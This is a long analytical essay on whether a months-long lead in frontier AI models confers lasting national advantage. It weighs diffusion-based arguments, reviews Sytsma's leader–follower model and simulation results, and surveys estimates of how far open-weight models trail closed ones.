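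If the most valuable work involves tasks so long that only the newest closed models can handle them, adopters with access to those models start with a real advantage. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on American strategy, treats the difficulty of catching up as a variable. Where catching up is hard, diffusion still matters, but a country has more reason to protect the know-how and resources behind its lead. Public weights make catching up easier, which weakens that reason.

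Ding's theory becomes more relevant when countries have equally good models, but this doesn't favor any particular country. People who think adoption counts for more than the lead disagree sharply about which country is better at using the models.

### Who is ahead in the marathon

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding argues that Washington has prepared for a sprint, in which the first country to build artificial general intelligence wins, when it should be preparing for a "diffusion marathon" over decades. He recommends training many more ordinary AI engineers, including at community colleges, and perhaps giving small companies vouchers to learn new techniques from leading ones. He also opposes shutting out Chinese students, who add to the supply of AI engineers in the United States.

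Schneider and Mittelsteadt made a similar case in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, published in Noema magazine in 2023. They expected any American lead in algorithms to be "fleeting at best", because researchers move between countries, spies steal secrets, and open-source developers catch up. Learning from someone else's algorithm is also much easier than building a jet engine from someone else's blueprints. They thought the lead in chips was more secure, but not secure enough to rely on. They recommended instead removing obstacles to the use of AI by mapping which existing laws apply to it, approving trustworthy makers of medical software rather than each new version, and avoiding licensing requirements. They also recommended spending on AI safety, partly to prevent a public backlash.

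They were right that public models would keep being released, but they were thinking of companies like Meta, whose models Chinese firms could download. The best open-weight model is now Chinese, so American firms can also use a rival's work for free.

War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, calls people who hold this view "marathoners" and considers them the dominant camp of experts in both the United States and China. There is a good deal of evidence that China's government agrees. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years. Chinese policymakers have put more emphasis on efficient models and on getting AI into use. Research summarized by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes deploying AI across many sectors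 of the physical economy as a Chinese priority.

Some analysts conclude that China is already winning. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China has deployed AI rapidly in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals, and may be years ahead. Gradient Flow's 2025 newsletter *The Real AI Race* reports that many Chinese hospitals adopted DeepSeek's open-weight models within weeks of their release, for jobs such as sorting pathology slides and writing discharge summaries. It also cites an IBM survey in which half of large Chinese enterprises had AI in production, compared with about a third of American ones.

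Ding thinks the United States is better placed. He sorted the indicators in global technology rankings into those that measure invention and those that measure spread, such as the use of cloud computing. China ranked about thirty places lower on the measures of spread than on the measures of invention. He also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, as a rough sign that they could teach the subject. He found about 100 in China and 400 in the United States.

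Both sides are measuring something real. Hospitals that install a model within weeks show how much easier public weights make the first step, and the IBM survey covers large companies. But Ding's theory is about smaller firms and changes in how people work, which take longer and are harder to count. His own figures don't measure these any better, because they mostly describe conditions for adoption before the current generation of models. If specialists can't agree on which country is ahead today, a government can hardly base policy on its position in the long run.

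Ding also criticizes governments that have only recently begun to focus on diffusion. The Trump administration's AI action plan names slow adoption as the main bottleneck, but he told the South China Morning Post that this was like treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds out. He thinks the administration's other policies have hurt America's ability to spread the technology.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre take a middle position and do not choose between the two kinds of race. They count at least five AI races between the United States and China, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organizations, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the technology that other countries use. In their view, being first to the frontier is not enough to win.

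### The military version

Kyle Dotterrer, an army captain and research scientist, made the military argument in early 2026 for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that new AI techniques cross borders within months or weeks, which he calls idea fluidity. The physics behind nuclear weapons has also been public for most of a century, but only nine countries have them, because governments can restrict enriched uranium and the equipment needed to make it. Chips are sold commercially all over the world and are much harder to deny to an adversary. So Dotterrer expects the advantage to go to whichever military can get available models into the field fastest.

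Dotterrer thinks resources still matter. A military needs its own chips, often on ships, in aircraft or at bases with unreliable connections, where it can't rely on a model in a Virginia data center. It also needs people who understand both the software and the fighting. The US Army trains such officers, but Dotterrer reports that they are less likely to be promoted than their peers. He argues that China has arranged its institutions to move commercial technology easily into military use. The Pentagon has responded with an order to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their public release.

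Dotterrer puts the lag of open-weight models at three months. Suppose an army takes a year to field a new closed model, while its rival waits three months for an open-weight equivalent and takes six more to field it. The rival has the capability three months earlier, so the army's lead was worth nothing. If the army instead follows the thirty-day rule, it is eight months ahead. A lead in models and fast adoption therefore make each other more valuable, at least for a military. Dotterrer's argument shows that slow adoption can waste a lead, but not that a lead is unimportant to a military that adopts quickly.

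The lead also shrinks when models have to run on equipment in the field. Dotterrer estimates that frontier capabilities reach consumer-grade hardware within twelve months. If a model has to run on a small computer with no network connection, both sides may be using roughly last year's frontier capabilities, regardless of which has the best data centers.

The weakest part of his case is the claim that leading laboratories publish detailed methods, since even open-weight releases usually leave them out. The finished model does spread reliably, and a rival can use it at once, but the rival learns less from it about how to build the next one than it would from the methods.

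### If AI can improve and install itself

AI, unlike the dynamo, might be able to design better versions of itself and reorganize the workplaces that adopt it. Each ability would weaken a different part of the adoption view.

If AI speeds up its own research, a small lead could become a very large one before the rest of the economy has reacted. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement wouldn't remove the limits that matter, which are outside the model: safety rules, slow institutions and the time people need to change. In 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere near self-improving AI. That judgment is now more than a year old, but their main argument doesn't depend on it.

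Their answer works for effects that depend on millions of people changing how they work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) allows that AI research could speed up dramatically while most of the public hardly notices, though it treats this as the bearish case. But a leader that wants power may not need economy-wide adoption. It can use its best model in its own research, in intelligence work or in a few weapons programs, where a small number of people decide. Ding's theory mostly leaves this out. He told Schneider that technology also affects military power, but that he was mostly concerned with economic power. A country could adopt AI more widely than its rival and still lose if the rival found a decisive military use for it first.

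Ding's theory centers on countries' shortage of skilled engineers, which might matter less if AI can install itself. If a model can study a firm's records, write the software to connect them and train the staff, a country needs fewer engineers to spread AI. In the roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI was "sui generis" for this kind of reason, with its self-replication driving its diffusion. Ding did not address this question in his published response.

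When Schneider's co-host, Teddy Collins, suggested that software spreads more easily than machinery, Ding conceded that his expectation of several decades might be "a bit outdated in a software-based world". He then pointed out that researchers who measured past technologies had found only a slight shortening of diffusion times, and that fewer than 3% of American companies were using machine learning in a 2018 government survey. That survey is too old to be strong evidence about today's chatbots and agents. The measure of diffusion time in his reply holds up better. It runs from when a technology reaches 1% adoption in an early industry to when the median industry reaches 50%.

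AI that installs itself would probably still face non-engineering obstacles. Somebody has to take legal responsibility for a medical diagnosis, and an employee who thinks a system will replace her has reasons not to cooperate with it. A new company with no existing staff or habits could avoid some of these problems. Ding mentions a similar idea, that latecomer countries without old institutions to protect may adopt more easily. If this is right, the first big gains from AI could go to new firms, which may well want the best model they can get.

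### Leads of months and cases of decades

The leads in the historical cases were also longer than today's. Germany was ahead in chemicals for decades and Japan was ahead in consumer electronics for years, but neither lead decided the outcome. A lead of a few months looks even less likely to do so, and this is the best historical argument for the adoption view.

But none of the earlier leads compounded the way a lead in automated AI research might. Better dyes, for example, didn't make German chemists ten times as productive at inventing the next ones. Adoption also took decades in those cases. Three months is less than 1% of a forty-year adoption period, but 5% of a five-year one and 25% of a one-year one. The faster AI spreads, the more a short lead matters, so evidence of quick adoption would weaken the case for ignoring the lead.

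Ding accepts that people who follow AI every day know more about it than he does. His only reply to those who expect everything to happen within the decade is that the debate gives too little weight to how long earlier technologies took to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor are less inclined to compromise. They regard their view and that of *AI 2027* as different accounts of how technology affects society and doubt that the two can be combined coherently, and they expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale".

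## A model of when a head start grows and when it fades

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, combined the economic parts of the two views in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published in February 2026. He wrote equations for a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc of countries, and worked out when the leader's head start shrinks and when it grows. Both views follow from the same equations with different parameter values.

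In this framework, a leader has a decisive economic advantage when the forces that widen its lead outweigh the forces that close it, so that no policy open to the follower can restore the balance, barring a large outside shock. The definition doesn't require a lead of any particular size, so a small lead can be decisive and a large one can be temporary. Sytsma takes no position on whether the leader could turn its income into military or political power.

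### Three gaps that feed each other

Sytsma tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap is the difference in how productive their technology is. The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI labor they have at work, and the hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centers and energy available to run it. He measures the gaps in natural logarithms, so a technology gap of 0.125 makes the leader e^0.125, or about 1.13, times as good. The gaps change each year as follows:

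- change in technology gap = φ + λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- change in deployment gap = ξ + ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − bottleneck
- change in hardware gap = ψ + μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, which is whatever lets the leader pull away for a limited time, such as better laboratories or lighter regulation. These terms fade out afterwards.

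Each λ describes how a gap changes by itself, shrinking if λ is negative and growing if it is positive. Sytsma always makes λz and λh negative, because followers copy products and build their own data centers. In his model, λx can have either sign. It is negative if leaks, imitation and catch-up research shrink the technology gap, and positive if the leader's better models help it build still better ones faster than the follower can copy them.

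The other parameters connect the gaps. β measures how much a country learns from running AI at scale, ρ measures how much an improvement in technology widens its use, and μ measures how much of the leader's extra income goes into hardware. When deployment outpaces the available hardware, the bottleneck term slows it, and a country learns only from the deployment its hardware can support.

If capital costs the same in both places and adjusts quickly, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap. If capital adjusts slowly, the income gap starts at 70% of that sum and grows to the full amount over several years as investment responds.

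### A three-month head start

The role of λx is easiest to see with all the other feedbacks switched off. If the leader's technology pulls away at a rate of 0.5 a year for three months, the gap reaches 0.125, which puts the leader 13% ahead. With λx at −0.25, which Sytsma uses to illustrate a "scaling wall", the gap then halves every 2.8 years. With λx at +0.1, which he uses to illustrate an intelligence explosion, it doubles every 6.9 years. The table also includes 0.5, the highest value he allows.

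| λx | Lead after 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.25 | 10% | 4% | 0.1% |
| +0.1 | 15% | 23% | 2.5 times |
| +0.5 | 23% | 4.6 times | 100 times already passed in year 8 |

A head start here is the period when the leader pulls away, while a lag is the time a follower needs to match a model. The two are similar in size, though. If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months and half of that counts toward productivity, as Sytsma assumes elsewhere, a three-month lag amounts to a productivity gap of about 19%.

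A short lead takes time to become large, even when λx is positive. Even at λx = 0.5, the leader is only 23% ahead after a year. These equations describe a much slower process than the software intelligence explosion discussed earlier, in which a three-month lead could become a 32-fold advantage in efficiency.

### Divergence without self-improving AI

The leader can also pull away when λx is negative, through two loops that involve the rest of the economy.

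The first is the **deployment flywheel**. Wide use of AI generates data and experience that improve the technology, and better technology brings wider use. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps grow if the strength of this loop, β × ρ, is greater than the strength of catch-up, λx × λz. With λx at −0.25 and λz at −0.2, the strength of catch-up is 0.05. If β and ρ are both 0.2, the loop's strength is 0.04 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, it is 0.09 and the lead eventually grows, doubling about every nine years.

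The second is the **hardware reinvestment loop**. The leader spends part of its extra income on chips and data centers, which let it run more AI, learn more from doing so, and earn more. This loop matters when hardware limits deployment. A hardware shortage slows both the leader and the follower, but the leader has more money to spend on ending it. With λx at −0.25, λh at −0.15 and μ at 0.05, the loop outweighs catch-up if β is above 0.5. Sytsma's range for μ goes from 0.003 to 0.1, which he matches to spending between 0.3% and 10% of national output on AI infrastructure. The top of the range would be a wartime level of mobilization.

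Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include similar loops through data and computing power in a model of AI progress. They point out that the loops can run inside a single company, as revenue from better models pays for more chips, and that this is plainly happening already. They ask whether AI progress as a whole accelerates, and their rough estimate puts the self-improvement loop below the threshold for acceleration, though strengthening. A loop that speeds up every company equally wouldn't widen anyone's lead, but Sytsma's loops do because the leader starts with more deployment and more income.

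### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing every uncertain parameter at random from a range. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and simulated each one with fast and with slow capital. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

| Head start | Gap closes (fast / slow capital) | 100-fold income gap, fast capital | 100-fold income gap, slow capital |
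| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The gap closes in about a fifth of the runs, whatever the length of the head start, because in the equations a head start sets the initial size of the gaps but doesn't change the forces that make them grow or shrink. A longer head start makes a 100-fold gap within 20 years more likely because the gap starts larger and has less far to grow.

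In the remaining runs, the gaps were diverging but hadn't reached 100-fold by year 20. On average, the leader's income in these runs was only about 30% higher than the follower's. So even after two decades, some decisive economic advantages are small enough that the follower might not see its position as hopeless.

λx was above zero in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 of 2,024. The hardware reinvestment loop drove 80 of the others, and the deployment flywheel only two. Flywheels tend to turn into reinvestment loops, because growing deployment runs into a shortage of hardware. In a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with a positive λx and 14.5 years without one. The fastest cases took about three years.

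### How much the range for λx decides

The table's percentages are shares of the parameter combinations that Sytsma chose to sample, and they would be different if he had chosen other ranges. So the 46% for a three-month head start does not mean that a leader with that head start has a 46% chance of overwhelming dominance.

λx matters most. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five draws in eight were above zero. Every one of those runs diverges, because nothing else in the sampled ranges is strong enough to stop it. Well over half of all the runs were therefore bound to diverge before Sytsma drew any other parameter.

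Splitting the runs by the sign of λx is more informative. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have been positive, and 1,942 of those runs, nearly 80%, reached a 100-fold gap. About 1,500 should have been negative, and only 82 of those, about 5%, reached that gap. If the range had excluded positive values, Sytsma would have reported a 100-fold gap as a rare event. Other choices make little difference; lowering the threshold to 50-fold, for example, moves the result by about one percentage point.

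Sytsma based the upper limit of 0.50 on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which gives software a doubling time of six months, or a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He assumed that automated research would quadruple this rate, adding about 4.2 a year. He also assumed that half of software progress counts toward the technology gap, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after leaks and imitation. Multiplying 4.2 by a half and a quarter gives 0.53, which he rounded down.

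The weakest number in this calculation is the quarter, because the two sides disagree about how much of a speed-up the leader can keep to itself. If the leader kept a tenth instead, the limit would be about 0.2. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated researchers, which public weights make less likely.

The units also don't match. The calculation gives the amount by which the gap would grow in a year, about 0.5, but the model multiplies λx by the size of the existing gap. The two agree only when the gap is already 1, meaning the leader is 2.7 times as good. For a lead of 13%, a λx of 0.5 adds only about 0.08 in the first year, while for very large leads it adds far more than 0.5. A small lead would therefore grow faster in a real software intelligence explosion than in Sytsma's simulations.

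The lower limit of −0.30 may not be low enough. It comes from studies of how fast research loses its value, which usually assume a rate of 15% a year. At −0.30, a gap takes 2.3 years to halve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of what an international pause in AI development would need, uses a similar leader–follower model in which imitation closes 10.6% of the capability gap every month. That corresponds to a λx of about −1.3 and halves the gap in six and a half months. Gan chose this rate to fit a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had proposed as judgments rather than measurements.

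Faster catch-up seems more realistic for AI models because, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight ones have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. But Sytsma's technology gap covers production methods across a whole economy, and those may spread more slowly than models do.

### AI that can do every job

Sytsma assumes that AI can do any task a person can do, so the model starts after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In the simulations, one unit of deployed AI is equivalent to between 1 and 16 human workers. He reaches 16 because a machine can work about four times as many hours a week as a person, and he allows it to be up to four times as efficient.

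This assumption removes the main obstacle in the adoption view. If people are still needed for some of the work, adding more AI brings diminishing returns because the human work limits output. If AI can do everything, output keeps rising with deployment. Sytsma does assume that deployment takes time, and he bases the speed at which followers catch up on smartphone adoption, which went from 10% to 50% of the population in about four years. He also reworked the equations for the case in which AI replaces people imperfectly. While people are still needed, the feedback loops that run through deployment are weaker, but a decisive economic advantage remains possible.

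The model also omits trade, which could change the result substantially. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by Tom Davidson, examines similar runaway growth with trade included. Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow everyone else, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make money by, for example, having their systems tell German workers how to build better machines in German factories. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the gains.

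Davidson's argument implies that λx depends partly on policy. A government could try to raise it by restricting exports and guarding secrets, though this would hurt its own companies. Developers who publish weights lower it for everyone.

### Intervening after the gap has opened

Sytsma also took the runs that had ended in a 100-fold gap and tested two policy packages that a follower could adopt once the leader's income had reached five times its own. The first, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains and slows its research. The second, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

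The strongest version of full-stack denial prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases where λx was negative, but in only 12% where it was positive. In the remaining positive cases, it delayed the gap by 1.3 years on average. Containment did worse, preventing the gap in 19% of cases where λx was negative and under 1% where it was positive. Acting earlier generally helped more than acting more forcefully. When λx was positive, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower began early enough.

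The policies do poorly when λx is positive partly because of how Sytsma represented them. Even the strong version of denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so a value of 0.3 becomes 0.24 and the gap still reinforces itself. He tested policies that hold the leader back, but none that mainly help the follower copy faster. Full-stack denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs, whereas the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips mostly as the country that is ahead.

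### What this means for a lead of a few months

In this model, the length of a head start matters much less than the sign of λx. Lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raises the share of 100-fold gaps from 46% to 62% with fast capital, whereas changing λx from negative to positive raises it from about 5% to nearly 80%. A company or government that wants to know whether its three-month lead will last learns more from how quickly rivals copy its work than from the length of the lead.

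Leading companies also keep advancing after an initial head start. In Gan's model, a leader stays ahead if it keeps improving faster than the follower does through its own research, and the gap settles where the leader's extra speed balances the follower's imitation. The same happens in Sytsma's equations if the leader earns the 0.5 a year indefinitely and the other feedbacks are off. With λx at −0.25, the leader ends up 7.4 times as good as the follower, and with Gan's faster imitation, about 1.5 times as good. A lead can therefore last indefinitely even when λx is negative.

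Fast imitation also weakens the two economic loops. At Gan's rate of imitation, with λz still at −0.2, the flywheel needs β and ρ each to be above 0.5, up from a little over 0.2. In the reinvestment example, β would have to be above 2.5, but Sytsma's range for it stops at 1. The reinvestment loop could still work if the share of income the leader spends on hardware were near the top of Sytsma's range for that share. Sytsma argues that a hardware advantage can reinforce itself even when technology spreads fairly freely, but at the speed Gan assumes, that would take something close to a wartime effort.

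His simulations always give the same side the head start in technology, deployment and hardware. They leave out the case that matters most to the adoption view, in which a country is behind in models but ahead in using them. The equations can describe that case too. The flywheel example has β and ρ at 0.3, λx at −0.25, λz at −0.2 and plenty of hardware. If one country starts with a technology lead of 0.125, about 13%, and its rival starts with a deployment lead of 0.3, about 35%, the rival learns enough from its wider use of AI to overtake in technology after about 17 months. Its deployment lead shrinks for a little over four years, and after that both gaps widen in its favor. If λx is 0.5 instead, the country that starts with better technology narrowly wins, because a deployment lead then counts for only about a third as much as a technology lead of the same size.

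## How far public weights trail the best released models, and what keeps them close

In Sytsma's equations, what happens to a head start depends mostly on how quickly the follower catches up. For AI models, the most direct evidence of that speed is how long downloadable models take to match closed ones. Most estimates for 2026 fall between three and six months. The estimates vary with the tests researchers use, the date they choose and how close a match they require.

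### Why the lag changes every day

Raschka measures lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale. The firm's better-known Intelligence Index is less suited to comparisons over time because its tests change between versions. For each open-weight model, he looks back to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

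Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Its score of 337 matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. When Raschka repeated the calculation on December 3, the gap was 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Measured this way, the gap grows by one day every day until a better open model is released.

Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind the best released models when its weights came out on July 27. If no other open model overtook it, the lag had grown to about 195 days by November 4, when K3.1 Pro replaced it and cut the lag to 64 days. A measurement on November 3 would therefore have shown a lag of more than six months, and one taken the next day would have shown about two.

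A model that starts L days behind and leads the open field for D days is on average L + D/2 days behind during that time. For Kimi K3, the average is 145 days. If K3.1 Pro also leads for 100 days, its average will be 114 days. News stories report the lag at release, which is the smallest lag a model will ever have.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1. It scored 323, which is 14 points below K3.1 Pro, but that small gap corresponds to 84 days. Closed models improve in jumps, so an open model that narrowly misses one leader's score is compared with the previous leader, which may be months older.

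### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a model's ability from whichever benchmarks it has taken, with a method that psychologists use for exams. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty B and a slope a. The standard form of the equation is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − B)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how sharply scores rise with capability. Because the equation accounts for difficulty, two models' scores can be compared even if they took different tests.

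Epoch AI used these scores to compare the best open-weight model with past leaders on every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. Because the estimates are noisy, it recalculated all the scores on many random resamples of its benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up with a past leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

This rule is lenient, because an open model can lose up to 95% of the comparisons and still count as level. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months under this rule, and six months when it required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the old leader's. Raschka's rule is closer to the stricter version.

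The average capability gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. This is another reason to think four months is at the low end.

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open models had lagged by an average of about three months since January 2023 (3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3), with an average gap of 7 points. The study averaged over capability levels instead of days, measuring how long open models took to reach each level. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind, since the method changed and the earlier interval already included four.

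Mozilla reached a similar estimate from different data. Using what it calls a simplified reproduction, it fitted trends to time horizons from the evaluator METR and got a lag of about 4.4 months.

### One model, five answers

Kimi K3's estimated lag depends heavily on the index used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares two. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3 scored between two Anthropic models that were 37 and 49 days old. On a preliminary ECI score, it fell between two OpenAI models that were 133 and 161 days old.

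*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared models on four benchmarks of long AI agent tasks, such as software engineering and web research. K3 had a higher combined score than Claude Fable 5, the best closed model tested.

| Measure | Closed models at a similar level | Kimi K3's lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloutier and colleagues' agent benchmarks | Ahead of Claude Fable 5 | None |
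| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | GPT-5.5, judging by its release date | 3.1 months |
| Preliminary ECI | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Still behind GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |

A small part of the spread comes from dates. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16 and released the weights eleven days later, and Raschka counts from the release. Most of the spread comes from what the tests cover. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 is very good at both. scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers ECI for general ability. That seems fair, but someone choosing a coding assistant may care more about everyday usefulness.

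K3 did better still in Moonshot's own published results, beating Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, but Fable 5 on only 12. The benchmarks included no tests of long documents, cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and little serious mathematics.

### What public benchmarks miss

Developers can train for a public benchmark without copying its questions, by building practice tasks that closely resemble it. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably do this more aggressively, because their models tend to do worse than closed ones on benchmarks whose questions are private. It says its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low partly for this reason.

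How far open models trail closed ones seems to depend heavily on whether the test is public. One way to measure the lag is to count the time between a closed model first passing a certain benchmark score and an open model reaching it. Measured this way in 2026 across 17 benchmarks and many score levels, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

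Some of that difference may come from how evaluators test models. To keep their questions private, they often run Chinese models through outside hosts that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI has also had access to some material from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and this may have helped closed models. Both problems make open models look further behind than they are, though probably not by enough to explain a doubling of the lag.

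Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese open-model developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American laboratories do, because they want to be seen as close behind. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to this, since the models are strong. He finds them less robust in use, especially in long sessions, and far behind on a few unusual tests. He notes that closed models can have the same problem, as Google's Gemini 3 had excellent benchmark scores but was little used as an agent.

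Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 to K3 for their daily work, even though K3 scored higher. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to benchmarks being a weak guide to real work.

The gap varies more between kinds of work than the average suggests. According to Mozilla, K3 debuted at the top of a website-coding ranking based on blind votes by developers. On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 rating points, which under the usual Elo formula means that judges would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts scattered through a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

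### Whether the lag is shrinking

In 2023 open models were much further behind than they are now. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V2 was the first open model to catch up with GPT-4, about 14 months after OpenAI released it. The lag briefly disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. It returned that September, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

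Since then the lag has gone up and down. The table gives Raschka's figures for some of the main releases.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

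R1, whose release wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off Nvidia's market value, was further behind the best released models than Llama 3.1 had been half a year earlier. Lambert (2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*) observes that every four to six months a new open model prompts claims that the gap has never been smaller.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. They conclude that the time has halved with each era. It was 8.5 months in the reasoning era, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 the following May, and 4.8 months in the current era of agents, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6.

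Three eras are a small sample, and the result depends on which model opens each era. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which is better than 8.5 months but well short of a halving. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader, which by then is usually a newer, better model.

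Projections from other data disagree. Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but never on ECI. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The only trend that seems reliable is that the lag fell from more than a year in 2023 to a few months afterwards.

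Even if the lag is stable in months, it now spans more releases. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days is almost two releases at the current pace, whereas R1's lag of 130 days was about one at the earlier pace.

These figures all measure past gaps, but a leader wants to know how long its current advantage will last. In July, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on ECI by about March 2027, eleven months after its launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Mythos Preview had been a big jump, so followers had further to go than usual. Raschka's figures suggest a faster pace, since K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index within five months of Fable's release. However, the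 two indexes' estimates for K3 differed by months, so the forecast could still be right on ECI.

### Catching up on a tenth of the chips

Developers of open models have far less computing power than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. The essay considers three ways to make up for this: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' models.

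Epoch AI doubts that companies with fewer chips invent better methods faster. Scarcity pushes them to be efficient, and DeepSeek has developed important techniques. But testing ideas takes chips too, and the richer companies can pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Copying takes fewer resources than inventing because the leader has already run the experiments that failed. Knowing that something is possible also helps. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories produced their own within months. DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI guesses o1 needed. In biology, a small academic team with only limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the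 shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

How much followers save on experiments is unclear. Final training runs account for a minority of research computing at all three companies Epoch AI could study. A company that learns from the frontier should be able to spend a larger share of its computing power on the final run. MiniMax does spend a larger share this way, but Z.ai does not.

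Copying also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new closed model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own. K3.1 Pro followed Fable 5.1 by only 64 days, so Moonshot was probably already working along similar lines when Fable 5.1 came out. Leading laboratories also benefit from their followers, whose papers they read and whose models they download.

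Trailing laboratories close some of the gap by buying training material. Laboratories now train models on large sets of practice tasks, called environments, in which software can check whether the model succeeded. Lambert reports that the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and that followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. He thinks the Chinese laboratories will keep up wherever someone can build an environment that resembles a benchmark. He expects them to have more trouble with accounting, law and health care, where the data is more often private.

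Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the steady lag is that followers always have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power and learn from them at about the same rate. By the same reasoning, the lag should grow if American companies' new data centers and chip export controls widen the difference in computing power. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

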